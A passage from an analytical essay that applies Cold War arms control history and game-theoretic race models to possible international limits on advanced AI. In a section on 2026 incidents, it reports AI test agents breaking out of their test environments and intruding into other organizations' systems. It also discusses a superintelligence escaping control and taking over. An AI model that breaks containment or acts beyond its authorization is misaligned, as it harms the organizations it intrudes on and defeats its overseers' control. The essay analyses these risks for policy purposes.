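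The Soviet position shifted in November 1946, when Stalin agreed to include permanent international inspection in the Soviet proposals. In June 1947, Gromyko proposed periodic inspections of plants that would stay in national hands. Goldschmidt thinks that a treaty along these lines could have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. Most of the commission objected that the proposal did almost nothing about hidden plants. The commission had already endorsed the American principles on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

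A better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up days before the vote, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that the talks had several reasons to fail, each sufficient on its own, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world.

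### The agreements that held for a time

| Agreement | Signed | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | the spread of nuclear weapons beyond the five states that already had them | still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | defenses against long-range missiles, to two sites each and later one | the United States withdrew in 2002 |
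| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | launchers for long-range missiles, frozen for five years | expired in 1977 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | expired in 2009 |

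Realists have at least five explanations for why these agreements succeeded when the Baruch Plan had failed, and all of them can be partly true.

### When a rival's gains mattered less

Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser argued that extra warheads add little power when two states can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Suppose states A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by A would destroy 95% of B's, leaving 50. If an agreement let A build 500 more, its attack might destroy 97%, but B would still have 30, enough to destroy A's largest cities. B would be almost as safe as before, so it should care little about A's relative gain.

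This explanation fits the ABM Treaty best. Large defenses might have stopped the few missiles that survived a first strike, so limiting defenses kept both sides vulnerable. The explanation fits the race in offensive weapons less well. SALT I froze launchers but not warheads, and both sides responded by putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviet stockpile did not peak until the mid-1980s, at roughly 40,000. It is also unclear why either side needed a treaty to stop building extra warheads if they were worth so little.

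Scholars who hold this view often blame armed forces and weapons makers for the excess. In *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, Perkovich (2021) recounts that Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, used to joke with his Russian counterparts that Los Alamos's real enemy had been Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory. The Russians said it had been the same for them. If such rivalry drove much of the arms race, a treaty could help a government restrain its own weapons makers as well as its opponent.

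A more cynical explanation is that the treaties banned only what neither side much wanted. The test ban allowed both to keep testing underground, and they went on designing new warheads. President Richard Nixon's administration proposed 12 missile defense sites in 1969, but funding for the first phase survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. The United States finished one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months.

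The INF Treaty is much harder to explain this way. The Soviet Union had spent a decade deploying its new SS-20 missiles, and it destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty while the United States destroyed 846. START I also required the Soviet Union to scrap half of its heaviest long-range missiles, which were among its main strengths. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to end the rivalry and whose government was short of money, made these concessions. Neorealists can point to Soviet economic decline, but their theory gives leaders a small role, and a different Soviet leader might have held out longer.

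Rough parity better explains when the two countries agreed to limits. A freeze while the United States was ahead would have applied equally to both sides but kept the Soviet Union from catching up. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, notes that Soviet leaders rejected early American proposals for this reason. They signed the test ban only after catching up in atmospheric testing, and they accepted limits on missiles as they approached equal numbers. SALT I even allowed them more launchers, which angered many in the US Senate.

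The two powers had to race for more than 20 years to reach parity. By then their arsenals had also become harder to verify. The United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948, according to Goldschmidt, so it could not have hidden a significant number. A country with tens of thousands of bombs could hide enough to destroy another country.

### Outsiders and satellites

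The NPT is openly unequal, so parity cannot explain it. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons, at least until they negotiate disarmament, and requires every other member to do without. But both superpowers gained on other countries without either gaining on the other, and in 1967 they presented identical drafts of the treaty while supporting opposite sides in Vietnam. The test ban also made it harder for other countries to develop weapons, though China and France refused to sign it and kept testing. The superpowers' shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons explains why they limited other countries' weapons, but not why they went on to limit their own.

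To limit nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to catch cheating. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, and in 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They could use satellite photographs to count missile silos, large radars and submarines under construction, but not the warheads inside a missile, so SALT I limited launchers. The earlier test ban had followed the same pattern. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from abroad, but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. Since they could not agree on inspections, they left underground tests out.

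In 1983, the United States also used satellites to spot a violation of the ABM Treaty, a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The radar was not yet working, so American officials had years to respond. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

Satellites had been flying for over a decade before the first limits on missiles, so they cannot have been enough by themselves to bring about those limits. On-site inspections came later, with the INF Treaty and START I. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how START I let inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice and permanently monitor certain facilities.

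Mutual vulnerability made imperfect verification acceptable. If the Soviet Union had hidden 100 missiles, it still could not have destroyed enough American submarines to escape retaliation. Because the Soviet Union had so little to gain from cheating, even a moderate chance of being caught could deter it, as in the earlier example of the AI limit.

### Competition inside the treaties

Brendan Rittenhouse Green disputes this picture in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), which draws on about 20,000 pages of American archives. He asks why the superpowers kept racing from 1969 to 1979 if the race was pointless. He argues that American leaders thought new technology could upset the nuclear balance, and hoped that an advantage would strengthen their hand in a crisis, reassure allies and force the Soviet Union to spend more. Congress was reluctant to pay for a contest in numbers, so American leaders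 used arms control to cap the number of weapons and kept competing on quality. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues debate the book with Green in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021).

Two other revisionists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, doubt that mutual vulnerability is permanent. In 2006 they modeled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it could probably destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. They attributed this to improvements in American accuracy and the decay of Russian forces after the Cold War. If they were right, then within 15 years of START I the United States had largely lost the vulnerability that made the treaties tolerable.

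Maurer applies a similar argument to each treaty. The ABM Treaty held back Soviet defenses while the United States kept testing better ones. The INF Treaty banned missiles on land but not on ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. START I cut the total weight that Soviet missiles could carry by nearly half and required no similar cut from the Americans, whose missiles were already light.

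The ABM negotiations are good evidence of these motives. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote in a 1969 memo to Nixon that he wanted an agreement that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best." A year later the United States proposed very low limits for both sides, and the Soviet Union accepted them in principle. The Pentagon then came to think Congress might fund more sites after all, and pressed for four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators retreated to a ratio of two to one and finally to equality. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), also by Maurer, traces these reversals through the Nixon administration's records.

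Officials who tell senators that a treaty will favor their own side may only be looking for votes. Kissinger's memo and the Pentagon's private demands are stronger evidence of what the Americans hoped to gain. Historians have seen much less of the Soviet archives, so they know less about what Soviet leaders thought they were giving up.

Perkovich objects that the supposed advantages achieved nothing. In October 1969, Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, and Perkovich finds no sign that it worked. He credits the treaties with preventing an even more wasteful arms race. Glaser, writing in the same roundtable as Green, doubts that the nuclear balance was ever that delicate and thinks Green underestimates the military's influence on policy. Green replies that the documents repeatedly show civilian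 leaders making the decisions. He accepts that mutual vulnerability lasted throughout the Cold War, so the dispute is mainly about whether leaders trusted it to last.

The revisionist account supports realists about motives. American officials compared gains with a military rival in private, which is better evidence than Grieco had for the Tokyo Round. The account gives less support to the conclusion that such comparisons prevent agreement, because two governments can both sign if each expects to gain more than the other. Suppose Washington thinks a treaty is worth 4 to itself and 3 to Moscow, while Moscow thinks the reverse. Under Grieco's formula both value it at 4 + k, so the more each cares about relative gains, the more it wants the treaty.

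The two expectations cannot both be right, so an agreement that depends on both is fragile. Pentagon officials accepted the ABM Treaty partly because it let the United States continue research and withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. Three decades later, the United States withdrew to build new defenses.

### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still keep to the limits. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, describe a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a replacement.

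Russian president Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. By August, the two countries were not holding talks, and Moscow saw no point in making new proposals, according to a source quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States had confirmed that it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

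On November 19, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and made no commitment to limit weapons, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). China has long refused to join formal nuclear talks with the other two countries, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than theirs. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject a freeze in the 1950s.

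A third major power also makes parity harder to define. Some American officials and advisers think the United States needs enough weapons to deter Russia and China together. If the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on as many as the United States, no agreement can satisfy both unless China has none. In Snidal's model, additional powers make states less concerned about relative gains, but here they have the opposite effect because the United States fears it might have to fight both rivals at once.

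### Conditions to check for AI

No Cold War agreement depended on every favorable condition. The NPT, for example, did not require parity. But a limit on two rivals' most capable AI systems would resemble the ABM Treaty, SALT I and START I more than the NPT, because each side would give up some of its own power.

Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate after a first strike, and they see no obvious point where this happens with AI. They add that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, and *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) predicts that weaponized AI will be neither. This prediction is more convincing for copying a finished model than for training a new one, which still takes large data centers.

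Parity may be the hardest condition to meet early. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses the Baruch Plan to argue that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. The leader, however, objects to giving up its lead. In NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, Maurer's first rule for competitive arms control is that the United States should avoid limiting military technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. A government that followed this rule would refuse to limit AI as long as it thought it was well ahead.

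| What helped in the nuclear case | What to check for AI |
|---|---|
| Beyond a certain point, more weapons added little power. | Could a state that fell behind in AI still deter the leader? |
| The two sides were roughly equal, or each expected to gain from the terms. | How large is the lead, is it shrinking, and does either side expect to win outright? |
| Satellites could count what the treaties limited. | Can the other side count the chips, data centers or training runs that a limit covers? |
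| A violation took years to become dangerous. | Is the breakout time longer than the time needed to detect cheating and respond? |
| Some of the banned activities were worth little to either side. | Are there AI systems or uses that both governments would willingly do without? |
| Few other states could take advantage of the limits. | Could the two governments stop a third country or a company from overtaking them? |
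| Governments controlled the weapons. | Can each government make its own AI companies comply? |
| Neither side had to give up its main protection first. | Do both sides' obligations start together, and can each resume quickly if the other cheats? |

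## Whether a shared risk of catastrophe outweighs the rivalry

Realists consider survival a state's most basic aim. A state should therefore not hurry to build something that might destroy it, and if the same thing might destroy its rival, both have a reason to hold back. Some scholars conclude that realism itself supports restraint on superintelligence. The weak point in this argument is that a government may expect its rival to build the system anyway.

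### The Manhattan Trap

In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman respond to Americans who want their country to race to superintelligence through a program like the Manhattan Project. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they make the race extremely dangerous.

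One danger is war, because if B is close to a decisive advantage, A has a strong reason to stop it first, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centers and chip factories. A is unlikely to miss a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. If A held off because it did not understand what superintelligence could do, B would have no rival to race against. If A held off because it expected to win, the race would be too close for B to spare any time for safety. The possibility of theft does not help B either, since A will keep pace if it can steal B's work and will have more reason to attack if it cannot.

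If AI could give a state a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be both worse and more likely. A system that could overpower any army could overpower its owner's army too. Its lead would probably be decisive only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in realist terms that a state that won the race might end anarchy by ruling the others, but a superintelligence that escaped control might rule instead.

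Finally, the few people who commanded a superintelligence could overpower the rest of their own country. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that the project's supporters wanted to protect.

War and loss of control threaten both sides, but the danger of concentrated power is not equally shared, because a government that already concentrates power may not mind concentrating more. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to a race for superintelligence. They accept that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without joining such a race, but a government that keeps improving its AI for business and defense may end up in one without deciding to.

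### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches this description only if the first number in each cell is the column player's. Read the usual way, it would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.)

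If B thinks A will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to B, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 1/9 (about 11%), compared with 50% in the earlier trust dilemma between A and B. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

The threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth 10 in this example, a number chosen for illustration. If it were worth only 3, B would again need to be 50% confident. Concern for relative gains also raises the threshold. If mutual restraint is still worth 10 and each state values an outcome at V − rW, as before, *p* has to be at least (1 + r)/(9 − 9r). This threshold is one third when r is 0.5, and B would need complete certainty when r is 0.8.

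A LessWrong essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates how risky superintelligence must be before a state would rather not build it, even if its rival is not building it either. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than not building once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is not building, but it does affect how sure the state must be that its rival is not building.

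*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) also describes a stag hunt, but emphasizes commercial benefits and avoiding dangerous misunderstandings. The relative-gains objection applies to commerce, but it is harder to make against cooperation to prevent a catastrophe that would ruin both sides.

### When building still looks safer

Katzke and Futerman give a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction. A government that wants to minimize the risk of either outcome will then build superintelligence, even though it knows this endangers everyone.

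The result depends on treating domination and extinction as equally bad. Suppose China would also run a 10% risk of losing control, and that domination is only *x* times as bad as extinction. Not building then has an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9*x*), compared with 0.1 for building, so not building is better if *x* is below about 0.44. The physicist Arthur Compton went much further when he discussed the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

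The 20% chance of a Chinese project may also depend on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. An agreement could have the opposite effect, and if it brought the chance below 10%, the same government would hold back. In this example, then, fear of extinction is not enough to restrain the government without some assurance about its rival.

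### Adding a catastrophe to the relative-gains game

In the earlier trust dilemma, A and B each got 4 if both kept the limit. A state that broke it alone got 3 and left its partner with 1. Concern for relative gains turned this into a prisoner's dilemma once r was above one third.

Now suppose that breaking the limit alone brings a probability q of a catastrophe that costs each side L. (In the discussion of cheating, q was the chance of timely detection.) Both then lose qL on average. If B breaks the limit alone, it gets 3 − qL and A gets 1 − qL, which B values at 3 − r − (1 − r)qL. Keeping the limit with A is worth 4 − 4r, so B keeps it if:

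qL ≥ (3r − 1)/(1 − r)

| r | Equivalent k | Expected loss needed (qL) | Size of catastrophe needed if its probability is 10% (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 7 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 170 |
| 1 | no finite value | no loss is enough | no loss is enough |

The limit is worth 4 to each side when both keep to it, so a loss of 70 from a catastrophe would be 17.5 times as large. That ratio is plausible if the catastrophe is extinction, but not if it is a bad year for the economy.

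The required loss grows so quickly because a loss that hits both sides leaves the gap between them unchanged, so a state that cares mostly about the gap gives the loss little weight. That weighting is hard to reconcile with realism, in which states worry about gaps because they want to survive. If B applies r only to ordinary gains and counts its own destruction in full, the condition becomes qL ≥ 3r − 1. The required loss is then 0.5 when r is 0.5, 1.4 when r is 0.8, and only 2 when r is 1. This version fits Mearsheimer's assumptions better, and under it a fairly modest shared risk can outweigh even an extreme concern for relative gains.

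Some models leave the shared danger out of the payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus a weight times its rival's, the same form as V − rW. Competition then pushes every country below the safe level of caution, because countries treat defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control as a future one. Governments may think this way, but the shared danger cannot restrain countries in the model because it doesn't affect their payoffs.

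A shared risk of catastrophe does not remove the need for trust. If A is already breaking the limit and a second racer adds no further risk, B faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, qL, whatever it does, so it still gains by racing. When r is 0.5, B has reason to keep the limit only if it is confident enough that A will too. It has to be certain if qL is 1, at least 50% confident if qL is 4, and at least 25% confident if qL is 10.

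If a second racer doubles the expected loss, B may prefer to hold back even while A races. This happens when qL is at least (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 3 when r is 0.5. B's choice therefore depends heavily on how much more dangerous two projects are than one.

### Can the danger cancel out?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe will not slow a race. In his model, the first state to deploy advanced AI incurs a cost and gains a prize if the system is safe, but both states are ruined if it is not. The expected loss from ruin is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it does not affect the state's choice between them.

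Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the second state gets nothing. Each state prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25, however terrible the catastrophe would be. But deploying is better than having no AI only if the prize exceeds 3.75 when a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, or 26.25 when it would mean a loss of 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range without making either state more cautious.

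The cancellation depends on A deploying if B waits. If A would also wait, nobody deploys unless B does, so the catastrophe counts in full against B's deploying. Tan recognizes this, noting that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. They model a choice made before a race starts, whereas Tan models a race already under way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

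Even a race under way can slow down if the racers can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. The firms race when the risk is low, but racing is no longer stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, as in a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

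Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and that safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Slowing to the pace of safety research then gives up five percentage points of annual profit growth. As a pair, the firms do better by slowing down than by racing forever if racing carries an annual risk of disaster above about 5%.

The two models differ mainly in what a rival can do after one side moves. In Tan's model, deployment settles the contest, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that falls behind can catch up and a firm that races ahead remains exposed to the risk it creates. Tan's model therefore describes AI better if the first superintelligence would bring an immediate decisive advantage, which is also the assumption that motivates the race.

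### Cutting corners to win

The discussion so far has assumed that a state either races or holds back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race in which each team chooses a safety level, which measures how much care it takes. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

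The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The next table applies the model's formulas to two teams when capability and safety vary over the same range.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
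|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. Adding a third team would raise the top left figure from 50% to 67%. More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners.

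The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to what they learn, so the model is weaker evidence against inspections than it seems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival notices. Information about a rival is probably more useful when the two sides have an agreement to enforce.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses gives up speed for complete safety but may still win. If two equally capable states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and ability mostly decides who wins, a mutual pause is stable under the paper's formulas once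 catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a state to pause even while its rival races, catastrophe has to be about 8.9 times as bad.

If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both pause, it will join a mutual pause without further inducement. The state behind will join only if catastrophe is at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Otherwise, the leader pauses while the follower sprints, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

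*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links falling behind to unsafe choices. In the experiment's game, two players who always choose the safe option earn 59 each on average. Two who always choose the unsafe option would earn 68 each, but they may lose everything at the end. Both do better by choosing safety only if the risk of that loss exceeds about 13%, and even then the unsafe option earns more in any single round. A laboratory game cannot reproduce a government's fear for its survival, which could make a state that falls behind either more reckless or more careful.

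### Why states neglect threats to humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears thought it was a problem for realism that states repeatedly fail to remove threats to humanity. No nation can outlive humanity, so these threats endanger every nation. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may neglect a danger to everyone because it sees a more likely danger to itself.

Sears's own explanation was more political. According to the abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, leaders can present a danger as a threat to humanity or as a threat to the nation. No world authority can speak for humanity, so the great powers decide which view prevails. If the national one does, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. Sears called this "macrosecuritization failure" and expected it to depend on:

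- how stable the distribution of power is;
- the power and interests of domestic groups that try to persuade the government;
- what political leaders believe about the threats.

He studied the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The failed Baruch Plan fits his account well. The Biological Weapons Convention is a doubtful success because the Soviet Union cheated. Three cases are too few to show which of his conditions matters most.

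His account does show that "The Manhattan Trap" is optimistic in assuming that governments already understand the danger. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on his work, examines how states adopted the atomic bomb and came to depend on it. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the article's author explains that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened all humanity. If governments are equally slow to agree that AI is dangerous, they may come to depend on it first.

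### How the danger differs from nuclear war

The Cold War treaties show that rivals can cooperate when they face a shared danger, but the danger from AI has a different structure.

| | Nuclear war | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | a government that attacks, and another that retaliates | the developer's own system, against the developer's wishes |
| How visible is the danger? | the bombs destroyed two cities in 1945 | there have been smaller incidents but no catastrophe |
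| Do leaders believe in it? | American and Soviet leaders did | some say they do, but they disagree about how likely it is |
| Could a more careful leader escape it? | no, because care does not prevent retaliation | possibly, and a leader may think so even if it is false |

In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not attack can expect to survive, at least while its rival fears retaliation. Tan shows that in this situation, a first strike becomes less attractive as war becomes more damaging. A state that refrains from building a superintelligence has no such protection if its rival builds one and loses control of it.

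Nuclear states could also compete in building weapons and protect themselves by not using them. The LessWrong essay treats building the weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and using them as a stag hunt. Building superintelligence might itself cause the catastrophe, so governments could not safely compete to build it and cooperate only on its use.

The fear that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere is a closer parallel, since the developers would have destroyed themselves along with everyone else. But physicists could calculate before the test that the probability was small. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so two governments that both want to survive may reach very different estimates of the risk.

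A government that thinks its own developers are more careful than its rival's may race harder because it fears catastrophe. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". If government B thinks its system has a 90% chance of being safe and government A's has an 80% chance, B expects that going first will reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 1 unit to B if the catastrophe would mean a loss of 10 units, and 10 units if it would mean a loss of 100. If both governments believe they are the safer developer, fear of catastrophe gives both a reason to race harder.

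### Belief after the 2026 break-ins

Several incidents in 2026 gave governments more concrete evidence than forecasts. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a test agent had broken out of its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the working systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

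Misconfiguration does not explain every case. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company contradicted its July explanation in a new assessment and found that the models' reasoning had been biased. TechSpot reported that Anthropic conceded its models are not "perfectly aligned".

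The incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation, but they do not show how likely a catastrophe is, since the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and the break-ins were limited. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treated the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organizations mainly as containment failures that familiar security measures could prevent. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, asked whether the disclosure was partly marketing. A government that accepts either view has little reason to raise its estimate of q.

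Tan expects the race to continue even after a serious accident, because the prize for winning would remain. Under his formula, though, an accident could have a limited effect. If it convinced both states that the chance of a safe system was 40% instead of 80%, the smallest prize that would make them race would rise from 1.25 to 2.5, which would stop them only if the prize were small.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that governments increasingly perceive the danger. They cite President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the AI safety institutes that followed. But President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fade. In September 2026, heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. This shows that some developers believe in the danger, but not necessarily that the leaders who would have to sign an agreement do.

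Trump has expressed both views. In January 2025 he said that AI could become "the rabbit that gets away," which Brundage and Werner take as a sign that he understands loss of control. By September 2026, after the first break-ins had become public, he was saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues take that quotation from a New York Times report. According to the report's headline, Trump also said that a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI. A leader who believes that can take the danger seriously and still want to win the race.

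## How the terms of an agreement can balance the gains

A leader who fears AI but also wants to win might still sign a limit that did not favor the rival. In the running example, the three-year limit is worth 3 to B and 6 to A. If A paid B 1.5 units, each side would gain 4.5, and B would accept no matter how sensitive it was to relative gains (k). A smaller payment may be enough, because each unit paid narrows the gap by two. If k is 2, B accepts any payment of at least 0.6.

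Compensation can balance the gains only if both sides agree on who gains more. If each side expects to gain 3 while the other gains 6, both will ask for compensation, and any payment makes the agreement look worse to the side that pays.

### Five kinds of terms

- A **freeze** keeps each side at its present level.
- An **equal ceiling** sets the same maximum for both.
- A **fixed ratio** sets different maximums in an agreed proportion.
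- A **side payment** compensates one side with something else of value, such as money, trade or equipment.
- **Benefit sharing** gives both sides some of what the technology produces, such as income, medicines or the use of AI models.

Negotiators can add either of the last two to any of the others.

Suppose B has 100 units of computing power and A has 10. This ratio is close to the American lead over China, which AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Without an agreement, in three years B would have 400 units and A would have 50.

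| Terms | B after three years | A after three years | B's lead in units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 400 | 50 | 350 | 8 to 1 |
| Freeze | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio of 8 to 1, with B at 160 | 160 | 20 | 140 | 8 to 1 |
| Freeze, and B gives A 20 units | 80 | 30 | 50 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Freeze, and A may use 20 of B's units | 80 | 30 | 50 | 2.7 to 1 |

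Both sides can cite a correct number against the freeze. B's lead shrinks from 350 units to 90, while A ends up with a tenth of B's computing power instead of an eighth. The result also depends on how much each side would have grown without an agreement. If A would have reached only 25 units, the ratio would have been 16 to 1, and the freeze would help A by either measure.

The equal ceiling is worded the same for both sides, but in these three years it restrains only B. The last two rows have the same numbers, but B could cut off A's access to the shared units at any time and restore its 10-to-1 lead.

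### The naval ratio of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a fixed ratio between the great powers' fleets of capital ships, the largest warships of the day. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan could have 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, or 10:10:6. Japan had wanted 10:10:7, and the US Navy had wanted 10:10:5.

The larger American and British navies had to cover more than one ocean, while Japan could keep its fleet near home. If the United States kept two fifths of its tonnage in the Atlantic, it would have 315,000 tons left for the Pacific, the same tonnage as Japan. The powers also agreed not to expand their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. This partly compensated Japan for accepting a smaller navy. The United States, the leading builder, also gave up the most. The blog Arms Control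 Wonk (2012) puts the American sacrifice at 771,000 tons, compared with 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan.

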